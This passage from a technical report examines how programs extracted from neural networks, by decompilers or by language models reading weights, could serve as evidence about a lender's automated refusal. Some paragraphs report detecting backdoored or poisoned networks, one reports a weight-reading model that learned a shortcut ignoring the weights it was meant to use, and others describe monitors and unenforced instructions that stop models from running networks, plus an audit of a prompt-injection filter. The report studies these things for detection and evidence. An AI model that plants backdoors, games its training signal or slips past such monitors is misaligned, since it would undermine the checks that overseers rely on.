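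Šekrst sets three requirements for admitting a report as evidence of a system's inner states. First, the report's content must stay the same when someone reframes the question without changing its meaning. Second, "I" must refer to the system throughout. Third, if training installed the words as the standard reply, researchers must show that the report depends on an internal state. To do this, they have to identify the state independently of the report, change it while leaving the prompt alone, and see the report change. Šekrst cites an experiment of this kind in which researchers planted known concepts in a model's activations. Under favourable conditions, the model's reports reflected those concepts about 20% of the time, with almost no false positives.

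These findings concern consciousness and models with at most 1.4 billion weights, so they do not show how often larger models misreport their reasons for a decision. But the two basic conditions also apply to such reasons. If a separate network calculates the credit score and a chatbot writes "I refused you because you moved", the chatbot is describing another system's decision. Its statement is a guess unless the chatbot received information about how that system reached its answer.

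Even if the language model made the decision itself, its explanation may repeat phrases that are common in refusal letters. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes tests that add something like a biasing hint to the input and check whether the explanation discloses it when it changes the decision. An explanation that omits it is misleading, but one that mentions it could still have come from a process separate from the decision, because the model can read the hint in the input and mention it whether or not it was the reason for the decision. This is why Šekrst asks for a change to an internal state while the prompt stays the same.

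A statement that does not meet these conditions can still suggest what to test. If the stated reason for refusing the applicant is the move, an expert can delete the move from the application and run the case again. The result is evidence about the decision even if the model's statement is not.

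## Methods for extracting a program from a trained network

The extraction method limits what a program can show about how the network reached a decision. A method that uses only the network's answers gives no direct evidence of the network's internal steps. Methods that start from the weights and activations can give such evidence, but researchers have mostly tried them on small networks that they trained on artificial tasks.

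### Decision trees and state machines

One early approach, used in TREPAN, fits a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) to the network's answers. To build one for the invented lender, an analyst would run past applicants through the network, find the question that best separates refusals from acceptances, and repeat this within each group until no group contains both. "Did the applicant move in the past year?" separates the 1,000 past applicants perfectly, so the tree would match Q ("refuse if moved"). But this result depends on the 20 applicants who had moved and had no debt. Without them, a question about debt would separate the applicants equally well, and the analyst could end up with P ("refuse if debt"). The analyst would not notice the mistake, because the method doesn't examine the debt unit or the move unit.

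Another early approach is to extract a finite-state machine from a recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of activations, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Suppose a lender's recurrent network reads payment records month by month and refuses anyone who has ever missed two payments in a row. A finite-state machine can describe this rule with three states, "last payment made", "last payment missed" and "two missed in a row". The current state and the new month's record determine the applicant's next state, and nobody leaves the third state.

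To extract a finite automaton from a recurrent network, researchers usually record the network's hidden state at every step for many sequences, group similar hidden states, and treat each group as one state of the automaton. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) instead adapts a technique that starts with many separate states and merges those that seem equivalent. The paper tests this method on the Tomita languages, a standard set of seven simple rules for strings of zeros and ones, such as "no three zeros in a row". The method extracted faithful automata from networks trained on all seven, and it did better with more data.

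Kolen raised two objections to the grouping method in *Fool's Gold* in the early 1990s. The first is that two hidden states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, and similar activations don't guarantee this. Kolen ran a small recurrent network from 1,000 almost identical starting points. At first all the runs produced the same output, but by the seventeenth step some produced A and others B. Putting these starting points in one group would have produced a machine that seemed to behave randomly, although the network was deterministic, and using smaller groups would only have delayed the problem.

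Kolen's second objection is that the extracted machine may reflect how the observer measures the network. He gives the example of an observer who checks a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals. If the observer records only "left" or "right", the records from wheels spinning at different speeds follow one type of grammar. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, describing the records takes a more complex type of grammar, although the wheels have not changed. In a dispute over the payment records, two experts could likewise present different machines because one sorted the network's hidden states into three groups and the other into five.

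These objections don't rule out finite-state machines altogether. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén note that recurrent networks can reliably represent the states of such a machine as separate regions of their activations, but also show that these networks can learn languages that no finite-state machine can process. An expert who offers a finite-state machine should therefore show that the hidden states grouped into each of its states later produce the same answers.

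Some extraction methods use even less information about the network. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici extracted state machines from a recurrent network without using its layout or weights. Such a method could help an outside expert if the lender refuses to share the weights. However, the resulting machine would describe the network's behaviour, not how its components produce it.

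### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for small recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS, trains a network on a task and then converts it into Python code in several steps. Its treatment of binary addition shows how this works:

1. **Training.** MIPS trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest one that gets every case in a large test batch right.
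2. **Tidying the weights.** Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs, so MIPS converts the network to a simpler equivalent. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. **Finding whole numbers in the hidden state.** For binary addition, about 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters. Four clusters can stand for two bits, and here one bit was the current digit of the answer and the other was the carry.
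4. **Finding formulas.** MIPS can now write the network's behaviour as a table that gives the next bits for each combination of current bits and inputs. It searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce this table and puts them into a Python loop.

The resulting program adds two binary numbers in the way children learn to add on paper, digit by digit with a carry.

The third step works differently when the hidden state stores larger whole numbers. If a hidden unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps between them are multiples of 1.5. MIPS would infer that the values stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 and then increased by 0.2.

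The second step, tidying, can make the extracted code much easier to read. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to add the last five numbers in a list. Without tidying, the extracted code starts with the values 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and updates them using obscure formulas. With tidying, the code stores the last five numbers and adds them up. An affected person could understand only the second version, although both come from the same network.

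Kolen's worry about the observer partly applies to MIPS, which tries every possible assignment of bits to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. This is fairly harmless, because renaming the clusters does not change the transitions between them. The more serious risk is that the clusters themselves are wrong, for example because one cluster contains two hidden states that the network treats differently.

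MIPS produced a program that got every test case right for 32 of the benchmark's 62 tasks. The language model GPT-4 Turbo did so for 30, including 19 of the same tasks. It saw only examples of inputs and outputs, not the recurrent networks, so its programs could not be evidence of how the networks worked. A program from MIPS is more plausible as such evidence because MIPS derived it from a network's hidden states, but a perfect score alone would not distinguish it from a program from GPT-4 Turbo.

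Michaud and colleagues also proved that their addition program is correct for any two binary numbers. The proof does not cover the network. If the network made a mistake on an untested input, the program would still give the correct sum and so would misdescribe the network.

MIPS failed on some tasks because noise in the hidden states produced tables with a few wrong entries. It failed on others, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, because the network stored information in continuous values that did not form clusters. This second problem would probably be common in lending, where a network may respond gradually to income or debt.

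The 32 successes also came under favourable conditions. Michaud and colleagues chose the smallest network that could do each task, and left out tasks for which no network reached 100% accuracy. A court, however, would have to deal with whatever network the lender had used.

### Translating a transformer into code

Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for transformers trained in the ordinary way. They translate the network into a program, cut the program down, and replace some of what remains with simpler operations.

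A transformer reads its input as a series of tokens, which in these experiments are single characters or numbers. It keeps a list of activations for each position in the series. Attention heads add information to each position from that position and earlier ones, and a small network called an MLP then transforms the activations at each position separately. After several such layers, the transformer calculates a score for every possible next token.

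The programs are written in D-RASP, a language designed to mirror these calculations. A D-RASP program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself, and has four main operations:

- *Select* scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one.
- *Aggregate* converts these scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions.
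- *Element-wise operation* transforms the values at each position separately, as an MLP does.
- *Project* turns the values at a position into scores for the possible next tokens.

The score in a select operation is q × A × k, where q and k are lists of numbers describing the current position and an earlier one, and A is a table calculated from the network's weights. The rows and columns of A often stand for tokens or positions, so people can read it. In the program for sorting numbers, for example, the largest entries in A are for numbers slightly larger than the current one, so the operation tends to select the next number in the sorted list.

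One part of a transformer gets in the way of this translation. Layer normalisation rescales the activations x at a position by a formula like this:

γ × (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

Here γ and β are learned in training, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The translation works by following each path through the network and adding up what the paths contribute. But the variance depends on all the activations at a position together, so the contribution of one path depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the division with a fixed multiplier γ′:

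γ′ × (x − mean) + β

If this change makes no difference to the network's outputs, there is provably a D-RASP program that always gives the same outputs as the network. Weighted sums of the program's variables also recover the activations in each layer, so the full program reproduces the network's internal values as well as its answers. This is a much stronger guarantee than a decision tree or a state machine offers.

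The change usually alters some of the network's outputs, and Huang and colleagues accept it if the altered network still agrees with the original on at least 90% of inputs. The extracted program is then an exact translation of the altered network. It matches the original only to the extent that the two networks agree, so it can be wrong about individual cases.

The full program is also far too long to read, because it has separate variables for every path through the network and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Huang and colleagues shorten it by replacing the information passing along a connection with a constant, which carries no information about the particular input, and measuring how much the network's output changes. An automatic procedure does this for many connections at once, searching for the smallest set of connections it can leave intact while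 keeping the outputs close to the original. It starts with connections between whole components and then moves on to individual paths, which avoids writing out the full program first.

The last step tries to replace the remaining tables and MLPs with known operations from a library, such as "match identical tokens" or "keep only the largest value". A replacement is accepted only if agreement with the original network stays high enough. This succeeded for only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLPs in the published programs. For the rest, readers have to interpret tables of numbers or examples of an MLP's inputs and outputs. A court would probably need an expert to explain these parts, and the other side could dispute the expert's reading.

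### The program for the most frequent character

The shortest programs need no such interpretation. One example is the three-line program for finding the most frequent letter in a string. For a network with four layers and four attention heads per layer, the full translation would have 16,201,616 lines. The shortened program does the following:

1. Calculate what share of the tokens read so far each character makes up.
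2. Use each letter's share as its score, and ignore the markers for the start and end of the string.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities, so that the letter with the highest score becomes the most probable answer.

For the string "banana", the network reads eight tokens, the six letters plus a marker at each end. The letter "a" makes up 3/8 of them, "n" 2/8 and "b" 1/8, so the program answers "a". The program matched the network on about 98% of test inputs before the last round of simplification and on about 100% afterwards. Essentially the same program was extracted from a network with only one layer, whose full translation has 56 lines.

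The deleted lines are informative too. The full translation of the simplest possible version, with one layer and one attention head, has 13 lines. Some of them let the network give certain letters or positions more weight than others, and one runs the MLP. Huang and colleagues could remove all of these with little effect, which is evidence that the network counts every position equally and doesn't need the MLP for this task. For the invented lender, the equivalent would be showing that cutting the connection from the debt unit changes no decisions. An applicant may care more about that result than about the remaining lines.

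Other programs have intermediate steps that are less obvious from the task. The program for copying a list with no repeated numbers first labels each position with the number just before it. After writing 23, it finds the position labelled 23 and copies the number there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9, that number is 6. If the program describes the network correctly, the network stores the preceding number at each position, and an expert could test this by changing the relevant activations.

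### How often the method worked

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers, with at most four layers, on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as copying, sorting and counting, and 17 formal languages (sets of strings that follow a fixed rule, such as correctly nested brackets). They trained the networks on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if at least one program agreed with the network on 90% or more of the inputs. If a task had several output tokens, the program had to match all of them for an input to count.

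| Networks trained on | Generalised to longer inputs | Program extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 algorithmic tasks | Yes | All 8 |
| 3 algorithmic tasks | No | None |
| 14 formal languages | Yes | 9 |
| 3 formal languages | No | None |

These figures are for the network that generalised best on each task. The link between generalising and successful extraction was close but not perfect. None of the ten networks trained to take three interleaved majority votes generalised well, but two still yielded programs.

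The 90% threshold also applied before the last simplification step, and some of the final, more readable programs fell below it. One program for the interleaved votes dropped from 92% agreement to 80%, and one for counting dropped from 94% to 86%. Most programs lost little or no agreement, and the final average was 95%. Anyone who relies on such a program in a dispute should check that the reported figure is for the version given to the court.

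*Decompiling Transformers*, LaCoCo Lab's summary of its own research, calls the programs "universal algorithms" because they are not tied to one input length or template. But the lab measured the programs' agreement with the networks only on inputs of up to 150 tokens. In a blog post about the work, Bakalova, one of the paper's two lead authors, limits the conclusion to small models and simple tasks.

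### What a failed extraction means

If an expert tries to extract a program from the lender's network and fails, the applicant may argue that the network has no consistent rule. Huang and colleagues would partly agree, because they think the networks that failed on longer inputs probably relied on a collection of shortcuts, which no short program can describe. They see the failed extractions as a finding about those networks.

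But they acknowledge that their method can also fail on a network that does follow a short program, for instance because layer normalisation can't be simplified. This may have happened for some of the five formal languages whose networks yielded no program despite being 100% accurate at every tested length. For one of the five, theory predicts that a closely related programming language can't express the rule, but the other failures are harder to explain. The method worked for brackets nested at most 2, 4 or 12 deep but failed for brackets nested at most 3 deep, which is hardly a more complicated rule. It also failed on a transformer that had learned "no three zeros in a row", a rule that Merrill and Tsilivis extracted from recurrent networks. Failure can therefore depend on the type of network and the method as much as on the rule.

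Whether extraction succeeds can also depend on chance and timing. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with the same design to copy lists without repeated numbers, varying only the random starting point, and extracted programs from seven. In another run on this task, extraction succeeded on the final version of the network but failed on one saved earlier in training, which was already 99.9% accurate on inputs of the trained length. If the lender has retrained its network since the refusal, an expert might be able to extract a program from the current version but not from the one that made the decision.

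Restricting the range of inputs sometimes makes it possible to simplify a network. Huang and colleagues had failed to simplify six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs but much worse on the longest ones. When they tried again using only the short inputs, they succeeded with three. An expert examining the lender's network might also succeed after excluding very unusual applicants. The program would then be evidence only about applicants within the chosen range, so it would be relevant only if the disputed applicant were one of them.

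A failed extraction therefore doesn't show that the network decides arbitrarily. A network that works well on new cases also may not follow a simple rule, because these experiments tested longer strings, not new kinds of applicants. The lender must still explain the refusal when extraction fails, since the CJEU held that a complex calculation does not remove that duty. The lender can still rerun the network with changed facts.

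### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by training a network designed to be easy to read. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) modified the transformer so that software can convert the trained network into a readable program. They did this because existing methods for analysing ordinary transformers took a lot of manual work and still did not produce complete, faithful descriptions. Huang and colleagues note that later models in this family also restrict activations and attention to discrete values, which are easier to express in code.

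Since 2025, researchers have also worked on weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most weights to be zero. A zero weight means no connection, so there are far fewer connections to trace. Tracing them usually yields a small circuit, and someone still has to work out what it computes and write that as a program.

Such networks can help a lender give better explanations in future, but they don't help much with a refusal that an ordinary network has already produced. Suppose the invented lender trains a readable network on its old network's decisions but leaves out the 20 applicants who had moved and had no debt. Like the decision tree, the readable network could then learn "refuse if debt" and still match every decision it was trained on. Software could convert it into P without error, but P would still be a false account of how the old network refused the applicant.

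Better training data would have prevented this mistake, but the two networks could still reach the same answers by different steps. The program extracted from the replacement network is therefore only a surrogate for the deployed network, unless someone tests the program's steps inside the deployed network.

If the lender makes its decisions with the readable network or the program itself, however, the program is the decision procedure, and the court only has to confirm that the lender was using it on the day of the refusal. Kolen made a similar point about state machines, that the network's inner workings no longer matter if engineers discard the network and use only the extracted machine.

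The table compares these methods but omits programs that language models write after reading a network's weights. Writing a program this way does not guarantee that it matches the network, so any evidence that it does must come from later tests.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Main gap in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree or rules fitted to answers | A way to run the network, or a record of its answers | Only the agreement measured on the tested cases | No evidence about internal steps |
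| Finite-state machine from a recurrent network | Usually recorded hidden states | Nothing in general, though it can be exact if the network really behaves like such a machine | The states may reflect how the expert grouped the activations |
| MIPS | The weights and hidden states of a small recurrent network that stores bits or whole numbers | A program that gets every test case right | Michaud and colleagues chose small, perfectly accurate networks |
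| D-RASP | The weights of a GPT-2-style transformer, and layer normalisation that can be simplified | An exact translation of the altered network, then at least 90% agreement for the shortened program | The disputed decision may be among the cases that don't match |
| Readable-by-design network | Data and permission to train a new network | A readable program for the new network | No evidence about the internal steps of the network that made the decision |

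## Programs written by language models that read the weights

A newer way to get a program is to give a network's weights to a general-purpose language model and ask what the network does. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could do this with small networks. Astra received the weights as rows of printed numbers and named the game that each of four networks had learned to play. It also repaired faulty networks and wrote new ones without training. In the studies that followed, language models extracted complete programs only from networks that language models had written. If such readings were reliable, an expert with the lender's weights could get a program in minutes.

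The MIT post rests on few trials. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) counts one to four attempts for most of the post's experiments and finds no stated grading rules, and the MIT researchers call the results early. Astra's access also varied between experiments. In some it saw only the weights, while in others it could analyse them with Python or run the network a limited number of times. This matters in a dispute because a model that can run the network can fit a program to the network's answers, and that program may be no better than a surrogate. The Czech news article *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* (Root.cz) reports that the researchers published their complete logs, so others could check the work quickly.

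### A Breakout network turned back into Python

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute began a three-day replication the day after the post appeared. They tested extraction on a network that Astra had written to play a miniature version of Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The network has 20,486 weights. It takes 600 numbers describing a 10-by-10 board, passes them through two hidden layers of 32 units each, and scores six possible moves.

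Astra and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 separately translated this network into Python. Each had the weights, the network's layout, the game's rules and source code, and a description of the inputs and outputs. They could analyse the weights with Python, but their instructions forbade them to run the network or any of its layers, simulate the game or use the web. Nothing enforced these instructions, though another AI agent later checked that neither model had broken them. Claude finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four.

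Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, though these matches alone don't prove that the programs and the network would agree in other states. Over 1,000 games, all three had the same average score, 502.9.

The two models also described the same steps. Two hidden units record the ball's direction, and four others compute where it will come down, allowing for bounces off the walls. The second layer then steers the paddle to that spot. Neither account gives the bricks a role, and the network does ignore them. Both accounts match the design that Astra described when it wrote the network. That description let the researchers compare the programs' intermediate steps with a stated plan, which nobody has for a trained network.

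Two further tests make it less likely that the models had simply written down a sensible way to play Breakout. Astra and Claude repeated the task without being told anything about the game, and their programs still reproduced the network's outputs in every board situation. They also translated Breakout networks made by three other language models. Two of these networks play very badly, and the programs matched their mistakes.

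This is good evidence, but it comes from a kind of network that is unusually easy to translate. Astra planned a rule first and then chose weights to carry it out. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are not zero, and the network uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. The weights that Astra set have a median size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000, so the units that choose the move are always fully on or fully off, and each one translates directly into an "if" statement. A network trained by trial and error on such a game has almost no zero weights, and the median size of its weights is 0.08. Translation was less exact for the Breakout network that Claude wrote, whose decision units have weights of only about 3. The program for that network matches it exactly only on board positions that can occur in a real game.

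The 49,189 matches are therefore weak evidence about how well a language model would do on a lender's trained network. The invented lender's network, with its weights of 0 and 1, is much closer to Astra's. A trained network may not contain a short program. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, its attempts averaged 50% accuracy, against 97% for a trained network of the same size. Nobody has a simple rule for recognising a 9, so Astra had no good program to turn into weights. Credit decisions could be more like Breakout or more like digit recognition, and this probably differs from lender to lender.

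### What readers find in trained networks

Language models have also done well at identifying trained networks. When Goworek and colleagues repeated the MIT experiment with four trained game networks, Astra and Claude each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. This result may overstate how well they read the weights, because the prompt told them which inputs stood for the player, moving objects, targets and obstacles, and each input belonged to a known square of the board. If an input is never active during training, its weights stay near their small starting values, so the first layer contains a rough map of where things appear in the game. A plot of the sizes of these weights shows Breakout's paddle along the bottom row.

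To find out whether Astra could read more than this map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment:

- In the first, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets.
- The second is Whac-A-Mole, where the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action.
- The third is a shooting game in which "up" and "down" fire shots instead of moving the player.

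Astra recovered the layout in all nine runs, three per game. It found the nine mole holes and named Whac-A-Mole every time. But it mostly got wrong how the games work. It described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, and it mistook the hitting action for one that the player avoids. It never identified the spaceship as the source of the bullets, and it called the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs. In one of three runs on the shooting game, it used the fact that the player never leaves the middle row to infer correctly that "up" and "down" fire at targets.

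A language model that found only the layout of a lender's network would list the facts the network takes as input. For the invented lender, that list would include debt, which has no effect on the answer. The list also couldn't help a court choose between R, which counts three facts, and S, which starts by guessing ethnic origin, because both use the same facts.

Kundu got a better result with three small transformers trained on text, each with about 7 million weights in the part that Claude Opus 5.5 could see. Claude had to find the attention heads that copy earlier text when a sequence repeats. It could do calculations on the weights in Python but could not run the network. Kundu then ran the full networks to measure which heads do this. Claude's list included the right head in all 15 runs. On two of the three networks, it also listed heads that copy only weakly. On one, it always missed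 another important head because it assumed that heads of that type must be in the first layer.

So a language model with tools can find some internal structure in a trained network. But this structure was well known, and Claude found it with a published method. Identifying a head is also a much smaller task than writing a program for the whole network, and Kundu did not ask for such a program.

Readers can also detect that something is wrong with a network without finding out what it does. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had poisoned during training so that a keyword would make it write gibberish. Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs, but it never found the keyword and named the wrong tokens as the trigger. A regulator could use such a reading to choose which network to examine first, but not to explain a network's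 decision.

### Prior knowledge that looks like reading

A language model's training data includes a lot about standard networks and datasets. The model can use this information to fill gaps in its analysis of the weights, and the result can be convincing. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of the network from the shuffling experiment described earlier, but no tools, dataset name or class names. The network sorts photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a very widely used dataset that lists its classes in a fixed order. In one session, Claude correctly identified what each of the ten outputs stood for.

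Ahmed then moved the four vehicle classes to different outputs, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. Claude correctly found from the weights that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 now formed a group. But it still named the classes from memory, in the standard order, and all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong. For example, it took the outputs for automobile and truck to be deer and horse.

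Ahmed compared 21 numbers or small groups of numbers that Claude quoted in this session with the actual weights, and all of them matched, so checking the quotations would not have exposed the mistake. An expert report written this way could pass a careful fact-check and still give the wrong reasons for a decision.

The same thing happened with less familiar data. One network sorted satellite photographs into six types of land with 99.57% accuracy, and Claude was 70% confident that the network sorted pictures of animals. Claude correctly linked a green feature to one of the outputs, but named that output "frog" when it was the output for trees.

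Kundu found that even the number of inputs and outputs can prompt a language model to answer from memory. To hide which of four standard control tasks each network had learned, Kundu gave every network eight inputs and four outputs, without noticing that LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, has the same numbers. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. In every run on the pole-balancing network, Claude found that the outputs came in matching pairs, which was evidence against LunarLander, but explained the pairs as the spacecraft's side engines. Claude was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

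In a lending dispute, the lender can say what each input and output means, so the language model reading the weights would not have to guess the labels. But the labels could still mislead it, because a model told that one input is unpaid debt will be biased towards programs that count debt against the applicant, as lenders usually do. P ("refuse if debt") is the program someone would write without looking at the weights. Q ("refuse if moved") is odder, so it is harder to explain as a guess.

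### Controls for the reader's prior knowledge

The simplest way to check whether a model's reading depends on the weights is to shuffle them and ask again. When Goworek and colleagues did this with the game networks, Astra's and Claude's accuracy fell to chance, so their earlier answers must have depended on the weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, did about as well on shuffled networks as on real ones. It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

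Passing this control is not enough on its own, because shuffling destroys the structure that any reader would use. Claude's confidence also fell when Ahmed shuffled the photo network, but its guess was still CIFAR-10 and it did not detect the shuffling. Kundu used ten untrained networks for a similar purpose, and Claude correctly classified all ten as untrained.

Swapping the labels is more revealing because it leaves the structure intact. For the lender's network, an expert could swap the names "debt" and "move" in the description without changing the weights. A language model that follows the weights would then write "refuse if debt", which the expert could translate back to "refuse if moved". A language model that relies on the name "debt" instead would write "refuse if debt" under both descriptions, and the two programs would contradict each other once the second was translated back.

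Reordering the hidden units is a weaker test. It leaves the network's answers unchanged, and Kundu found that it made little difference to how well Claude read the Atari networks. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts before the reordering and 6 of 8 after.

The expert can also withhold the context and call the facts "input 1" and "input 2". The Breakout programs passed a test of this kind. But withholding names doesn't always remove the clues, as the LunarLander result shows. In a second attempt, Kundu gave the networks ten inputs and five outputs. Another standard task happens to have the same numbers of each, and Claude named that task in 21 of 28 attempts. It was right in all seven responses that mentioned some inputs might be unused, and wrong in all the others.

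Unfamiliar tasks test how a reader performs when it can't take the answer from memory. An expert could train a test network on the lender's inputs to follow a rule that no real lender would use, such as accepting only people who have unpaid debt. If the reader's output describes this network as refusing people with debt, its account of the real network deserves little trust. Goworek and colleagues' new games served the same purpose, though Astra could still rely on its memory of similar games.

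Finally, separate readers can check each other if their mistakes are independent. Repeated runs of one model are not enough, because they can all make the same mistake. In 15 runs, Kundu asked Claude which language a small text network had been trained on. Claude answered "English" every time, although ten of the runs used networks trained on Python code or romanised Japanese. Claude and Astra come from different companies, so their agreement about the Breakout network is stronger evidence. But both have probably learned from many of the same public texts, and Astra had written the network itself.

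These controls test the language model, which can pass them and still make a mistake about the disputed network. Someone therefore has to test the program it writes against that network, whether or not a court treats the program as machine-generated evidence.

### Models trained to read weights

A language model trained specifically to read weights might depend less on memory. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained one to predict the outputs of tiny transformers from their weights. Each training step used a different transformer, so the model could not memorise the answers. When it had to calculate a whole block of the transformer at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%. The researchers found that it had learned a way to reach this figure while ignoring the block's main weights, which was possible because part of the input passes straight through to the output.

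Kabra and colleagues then split up the calculation. The language model did the multiplications for one set of weights at a time, and ordinary code did the rest and combined the results. This raised accuracy to 99% on transformers the model had not seen. Those transformers had only about 2,000 weights each, and the method takes too much computation beyond a few million. It also predicts a transformer's answers without producing a program, and anyone with the weights can get those answers more easily by running the network.

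In a second experiment, Kabra and colleagues trained a reader to answer short questions about harmless faults in tiny transformers, then tested whether it could detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular input. Given one network with a standard backdoor and one without, it rated the backdoored one as more suspicious about 93% of the time. The figure was about 81% for a mixture of backdoors that included some designed to avoid detection. At a setting that caught 94% of the networks with standard backdoors, the reader also flagged 20% of the clean ones. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that it detects statistical traces of a backdoor rather than the mechanism itself.

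General-purpose models are improving as well. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested five of them on ten weight-reading tasks, such as naming what a network had learned or finding copying heads. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74. Software monitors the models' calculations to stop them from running the network, and any attempt it flags scores 0 until a person reviews it. Nobody had yet reviewed the flagged attempts, so the true scores could be higher. Each model made only one or two attempts per task.

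*WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) changes networks rather than explaining them. Claude wrote programs that add abilities to trained networks, but it could run the networks and check its edits.

Almost all of this evidence is very recent and comes from small studies. Goworek and colleagues had Claude and Astra write most of their code, and nobody has independently reviewed it. Ahmed ran most tests once, used Claude Code to assign the scores and had no second person check them. Kundu fixed the grading rules in advance and usually made three to five attempts, but trained only one network for most tasks. Companies can also change their language models at any time, and a later run may give a different answer, so an expert who uses one should keep the exact prompt and answer.

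Ahmed's readers also had no calculator, and following about 125,000 weights by hand may be impossible for anyone. Ahmed therefore proposes that future work test readers more directly by giving them a network and one input and asking for the exact output. In a dispute, that input could be the refused applicant's data. A reader that can't work out the score from the weights has not followed the calculation that led to the refusal, even if its program gives the right answer.

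## Testing whether the program gives the network's outputs

An extracted program that doesn't output a refusal for the disputed applicant can't explain the refusal. The expert first reruns the network on the applicant's data to see whether it produces the recorded refusal, then runs the program on the same data to see whether it gives the same result.

### Rerunning the disputed decision

The rerun has to repeat the conditions of the original decision, so the expert needs to recover:

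- the version of the network that the lender was using that day
- the applicant's data as they stood then, including any mistakes the lender has since corrected
- the preprocessing, which is the code that turns an application into the numbers the network receives
- the decision threshold
- any random settings, such as the seed that fixes a language model's random choice of words
- any rules the lender applied to the network's output afterwards
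- a record of what a loan officer saw and changed, if one was involved

Getting one item slightly wrong can reverse the result. Suppose the applicant moved ten months before the refusal, and the expert reruns the network six months after the refusal. If the preprocessing uses the current date, it treats the move as 16 months old, so the network receives a 0 instead of a 1 and accepts the applicant. A program that agreed with this rerun would explain that acceptance rather than the lender's refusal.

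Records often contain too little information for an exact rerun. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, scored a few recorded runs by AI agents, and none met the conditions for replaying the decision. The sample was small and scored by one researcher, and a bank may well keep better records.

A description of the system is a poor substitute for the system itself. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits the records of a filter meant to stop malicious instructions from reaching AI systems. The filter did not use the decision rule its developers had described. One rule in the records blocked some of the first 48 requests and none of the later ones, so identical requests got different results depending on when they arrived. Nobody could check the blocking threshold because the system had not logged the score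 it applied to. If a lender's system similarly depended on earlier applications, for example through a daily limit on approvals, the expert would also need to know which applications came before the disputed one.

### Rounding and close calls

Even with complete records, the rerun may give a slightly different score. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of a long sum can depend on the number format and the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The answer is 1 in the 64-bit format but 0 in the common 32-bit format, which can't store 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217) exactly. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites findings that, even when a language model makes no random choices, its output can change with the number format, the number and type of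 graphics processors, and how many requests the server handles together.

Such differences often leave the decision unchanged. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small image classifier on the same computer using two pieces of software for the calculations. The raw outputs differed for all 1,000 test images, but the predicted classes were all the same. They also found that a program could accept a request for one piece of software and use the other without warning. An expert should therefore ask for a log showing which software ran, as well as the settings.

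*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a tiny numerical change can reverse the order of two options with almost equal scores. If the threshold is 0.5 and the recorded score is 0.5000001, the applicant might be refused on one machine and accepted on another. An extracted program could explain why the score was so close to the threshold, but if it also reproduced the refusal, that would be partly luck.

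According to *DiFR* (2025), an exact rerun is possible if the model, software and device are all the same and the software is designed to give repeatable results. Otherwise, an expert has to allow for harmless variation. It helps to report how far the score was from the threshold. The invented lender's network gave the disputed applicant a score of 1, which was too far from the threshold for any plausible rounding error to have changed the refusal.

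### Output agreement in the lender's records

P ("refuse if debt") and Q ("refuse if moved") both reproduce the disputed refusal, so the expert has to compare them with the network on other cases:

output agreement = (number of inputs on which program and network give the same answer) / (number of inputs tested)

The table gives the results of this formula for the lender's 1,000 past applicants and for some groups of them. It also includes a program that accepts everyone, for comparison.

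| Past applicants | P | Q | "Accept everyone" |
|---|---|---|---|
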